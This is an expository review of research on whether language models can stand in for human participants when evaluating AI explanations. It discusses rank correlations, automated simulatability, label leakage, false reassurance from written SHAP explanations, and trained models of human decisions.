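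Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models on adapted versions of five human studies. They did not expect the models to match people's scores. Instead, they asked whether the models would put the explanations in the same order, and measured this with a rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of explanations, and *d* is the difference between an explanation's places in the human and model rankings. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The average score over all models and studies was 0.65.

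| Study | What people did | Conditions compared | Average correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Learned a rule from explained examples | 3 | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.82) |
| Reliance | Predicted incomes, with or without an AI's help | 3 | 0.67 (0.44 to 0.80) |
| Model improvement | Edited a medical model's training data | 3 | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.64) |
| Film recommendations | Rated how likely they were to see a film | 6 | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.77) |
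| Refused loans | Rated how willing they were to follow advice | 200 pieces of advice | 0.51 (0.48 to 0.54) |

Three conditions can be ordered in only six ways, so a random order matches the human one perfectly one time in six. Half of all random orders correlate positively with the human order. One model's perfect score on one of these studies is therefore weak evidence. Together, the 14 models matched the human order perfectly in 18 of 42 cases, compared with seven expected by chance. But the models learned from similar data and received the same materials, so these are not 42 independent tests.

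By a rough calculation from the published correlations, the models in the three smaller studies ranked about 79% of pairs of conditions in the same order as people did. A team that used a typical model to choose between two of these conditions would pick the one that did worse with people about a fifth of the time.

GPT-5 mini did best overall, averaging 0.88, while the newer GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71. Two recent Claude models matched the human order perfectly on teaching and reliance but scored −0.5 on model improvement. GPT-5 mini would probably score lower on a new set of studies, because the top score among 14 models is usually partly luck.

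### When is the order preserved?

Kenny and colleagues explain why a model can get the order right even if its scores are wrong. Let *μ*<sub>H</sub> be people's average score with an explanation and *ε* the amount by which the model's average differs from it. The model will put explanations *i* and *j* in the human order if

$$|\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j|<|\mu_H(i)-\mu_H(j)|$$

Suppose people score 70% with one explanation and 65% with another. If a model scores 90% and 88%, its scores are 20 and 23 points too high. These errors differ by 3 points, which is less than the 5-point human gap, so the first explanation still scores higher. If the model scores 90% and 91%, its errors differ by 6 points and the second explanation scores higher. Errors that differ by more than the human gap can also exaggerate the gap without reversing the order.

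The condition is correct, but researchers can't check it without the human results they hoped to avoid collecting. It is also hard to meet when explanations have similar effects. If an explanation has a benefit of 1 percentage point, about the average in Haag's meta-analysis, a model is sure to rank it above no explanation only when the model's errors with and without the explanation differ by less than 1 point. Simulated participants are therefore most reliable for large differences, which even a small human study could detect.

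Collecting more responses from a model does not solve this problem. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 responses were usually enough to recover about 93% of the comparisons in a model's full results. This shows that the model's ranking is stable, but it could still differ from the human one.

### How good is the evidence for 0.65?

The intervals in Kenny and colleagues' results account for uncertainty in the models' answers but not in the human rankings. In the teaching study, people averaged 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% in the control group. In a repeat with new participants, these groups might well rank in a different order. A model could therefore score lower for disagreeing with a human ranking that was partly due to chance.

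Unlike the other four studies, the loan study measured the correlation between a model's willingness ratings for new pieces of advice and how small a change each piece required. A high correlation shows that the model gives easier changes higher ratings, not that it ranks particular pieces of advice as people would. The human participants also preferred easier changes, but only moderately, so a model with a correlation of 0.76 might resemble them less than one with 0.50.

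Many of the materials were also new. The original teaching study was about blood alcohol, but the models had probably already learned the formula, so Kenny and colleagues invented a rule with unnamed features. For the film study, they could use only six of the original 21 explanations because the other materials had been lost. These changes were reasonable, but they meant that the models and the people did slightly different tasks.

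In the reliance study, the control condition had no AI advice, so comparing against it does not isolate the effect of the explanation. Kenny and colleagues tried a second version of the task, in which participants identified people's professions from short biographies. The models were so accurate without help that explanations could do little to improve their accuracy, and the researchers left this version out of their main results.

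Other research suggests that language models can predict large experimental effects quite well. A validation study listed in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) compared GPT-4's predictions with the average effects in human experiments and found correlations of about 0.85 to 0.94. But ranking three similar explanations is harder than telling large effects from small ones across many experiments.

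Kenny and colleagues present their method as a supplement to human testing. They suggest using several models and several versions of the instructions, then piloting the most promising explanations with people.

### When the model can already do the task

A language model may do well in a prediction test because it can classify the items itself. This matters for automated simulatability, in which a language model takes the human role in a forward simulation test. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used it to compare concept-based explanations of text classifiers. Their test had three phases:

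1. The simulated participant read a description of the task, sometimes with a list of the concepts that mattered most for each class.
2. It usually saw examples with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts that had influenced each one.
3. It predicted the classifier's output for new texts, without explanations.

The researchers ran 24,560 versions of this test with GPT-4o mini for about $7, which would have paid one of Hase and Bansal's participants for less than half an hour. The best method was non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks the classifier's internal activity into a sum of parts that cannot cancel each other out. Two other methods did worse than no explanation. Two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 produced similar rankings, but the researchers acknowledge they have no proof that people would.

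Explanations did not measurably help GPT-4o mini when it was given the real class names, probably because it could classify the texts without their help. The researchers therefore also tested it with the names hidden, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". Explanations clearly helped in these tests.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché and colleagues re-examined the method in 2026 and extended it to feature attributions and rationales. They balanced the test items by whether the classifier was right, so always giving the true answer would score 0.5. But simulated participants scored above 0.7 on several datasets after reading only the task description and the class names. If *m*<sub>right</sub> and *m*<sub>wrong</sub> are the shares of the two halves on which the participant matches the classifier, the score is

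$$S=\tfrac12 m_{\text{right}}+\tfrac12 m_{\text{wrong}}$$

Even a perfect match on the first half contributes only 0.5, so the remaining 0.2 must come from matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors in the second half. The simulated participants had seen no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, so they must have made many of the same mistakes independently. The same texts may mislead both models, and some of the "errors" may be correct predictions on texts that are mislabelled in the dataset.

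The same problem could affect human studies. If people and the model misread the same reviews, people can score above 50% on balanced items without learning anything about the model. These studies therefore still need a group that sees no explanations.

Explanations helped three of the four simulated participants slightly, but the fourth did worse with them. The content of the explanations often seemed to matter little. When the task was to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another mainly listed academic words that counted against the class, yet the average score was 0.712 with both. Explicitly telling the simulated participants to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

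Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulated participants relied mainly on their own knowledge of the task, although this does not prove they ignored the explanations. Improvements were clearest for easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the participants' own knowledge was less useful.

Hiding the class names allowed label leakage instead. The baseline that only named the class did best because it linked Class_0 to "surgeon" and so revealed which class was which. Replacing "surgeon" with a synonym would not help, because the synonym would reveal the class too. Poché and colleagues make several recommendations:

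- Include extra items on which the task model is wrong.
- Add a baseline explanation that only gives away the class.
- Use several simulated participants, preferably more capable ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test enough times, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulated participants can't already do.

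The models tested had at most 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and answered without reasoning first. Larger reasoning models might follow the explanations more closely, but they might also be better at the tasks and need the explanations even less, so they would have to be tested.

### What can a study without people show?

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used simulated participants to test whether written explanations are useful. A model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and SHAP scored how much each feature contributed to the forecast. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the scores into short texts of a kind rated highly for quality in earlier research. The same two models then made a total of 2,730 judgements as participants in five experiments. The table covers four of the experiments. In these, participants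 had the SHAP scores whether or not they saw the text.

| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text | Confidence without text (1 to 5) | Confidence with text (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge how far off a forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| Predict how a forecast would change | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Judge a new forecast after five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
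| Accept forecasts from real data | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Reject forecasts from falsified data | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

The texts did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, but they may still have helped. On the second task, for example, they multiplied the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 1.37, with an interval from 0.79 to 2.37.

The fifth experiment tested whether the mere presence of text raises confidence. Some participants saw the explanation for the right week, and others saw one for a different week. Accuracy was 45.0% without text, 47.9% with the right text and 45.8% with the wrong text. Average confidence in the same three conditions was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content. Their data support this but are not conclusive, because both increases in confidence were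 small and the increase with the wrong text just missed statistical significance (*p* = .051).

The largest effect came when the researchers falsified the household's past consumption data with unseasonal values, which made the forecasts unreliable. Participants noticed the problem half as often when they had a text explanation. Lukassen and colleagues call this false reassurance, because the texts described the strange inputs as if they made sense.

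But the participants also became less suspicious of the genuine data. The odds of calling a forecast unreliable were higher for falsified data than for genuine data, by a factor of about eight without texts and about ten with them. These figures are rough because participants rejected only ten forecasts from genuine data, but they suggest that the texts made participants more willing to accept any forecast, not worse at telling good forecasts from bad ones. That could still be dangerous, since participants missed more of the bad forecasts.

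No people took part in the study, so it can't show how the texts would affect human readers. Lukassen and colleagues think the texts might affect people more strongly, because people find fluent writing especially persuasive. But people might also gain more from the texts. A language model can read a list of SHAP scores without difficulty, so a written version adds little. Many people can't read such a list, and researchers develop written explanations for those readers. A lack of benefit for GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence that the texts wouldn't help a homeowner who has never heard of SHAP.

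The confidence ratings resemble human results such as Hong and Roth's, but they need similar caution because a language model might give higher ratings for different reasons than a person would.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the wording of questions that greatly changed their meaning. Language models' responses then diverged from people's, even for Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking simulated participants against people for every new application.

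*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) used language models to repeat an experiment in which people rated the accuracy of political headlines, with or without an AI's assessment. Some models reproduced the direction of the human effects, while others exaggerated or distorted their size. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth in GPT-4o's writing and judgements.

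### Models that learn from people's choices

Another approach is to train a model on what people actually decided. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, first collected decisions from 272 people. Each worked on one of four tasks, which were to predict incomes or reoffending, or to detect bias or toxic language in texts. They saw an AI's recommendation and the features or words that supported it. A small neural network then learned to predict their decisions:

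$$\hat{y}_h=H(x,\;y_m,\;e,\;x\times e)$$

Here *x* is the case, *y*<sub>m</sub> is the AI's recommendation and *e* is the explanation's scores. The last term lets an explanation change how much attention a person pays to each feature. Unlike SimEvals, which learns the correct answers, this network learns people's answers, including their mistakes.

The network correctly predicted 65% to 79% of decisions, depending on the task. These figures are hard to interpret on their own because people often accept an AI's advice, so always predicting acceptance might also have been correct for many decisions.

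Stronger evidence comes from Li and Yin's next experiment, which used the network to design new explanations that would push people towards a chosen decision. Each explanation had to support the AI's recommendation overall, but the researchers started from random numbers and never consulted the AI model, so the explanations were not faithful to it. They then tested the explanations on new participants and compared the results with those for LIME and SHAP explanations.

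The new explanations designed to help people significantly improved accuracy on three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxic language task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. The explanations designed to make decisions less fair also did so, for example by increasing the gap between groups in false predictions of reoffending. People's ratings of how transparent and useful the new explanations were did not differ significantly from their ratings of LIME and SHAP.

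This is good evidence that the network had learned something about how people use explanations. It also shows that an explanation can improve decisions without being faithful. However, the comparison with LIME and SHAP was not quite equal. To choose the decisions they wanted people to make, the researchers combined the AI's recommendations with human judgements, which was generally more accurate than either alone. The new explanations therefore passed on information about the right answer that LIME and SHAP did not have.

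*From Text to Trust* (Li, 2025) applied a similar idea to analysis written by language models. Showing people an analysis of every feature did not significantly improve their decisions. People relied on the AI more appropriately when a model of how the analysis affects them was used to choose what to show.

Researchers still need human participants' decisions to train networks like these, and more participants to test them. Li and Yin's network also covers only explanations that score features. A bank could train a similar network on its loan officers' past decisions, but would need new data if it switched to counterfactual explanations or hired officers with a different background.

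### Which uses are justified?

The best-supported use of AI models is to decide which explanations to test on people. If a model trained on an explanation's content can't use it to answer the study's questions, researchers can usually drop that explanation. Language models can help narrow a long list, provided that the explanations are very different and the models can't already do the task without them. Since language models sometimes rank explanations in the opposite order from human results, researchers should drop only those that do clearly worse with several models.

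Researchers can also use simulated participants to find problems in a study's design, such as explanations that leak the output or items that are easy to predict without an explanation. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulations to improve experiments before people take part in them. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) examines whether 14 language models can rate explanations during prototyping, and compares some of their ratings with people's.

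Researchers still need people to measure how much an explanation helps, because simulated participants can get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. They also need people to study trust, fatigue, time pressure and overreliance, and to find out who benefits from explanations. Asking one language model the same question 100 times measures how much that model's answers vary, not how much 100 loan officers would differ.

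The exception is an explanation meant for an AI reader. If a company plans to audit its models with an agent like the one in *AuditBench*, the agent is the real user, and testing the tools on people would be the proxy task.
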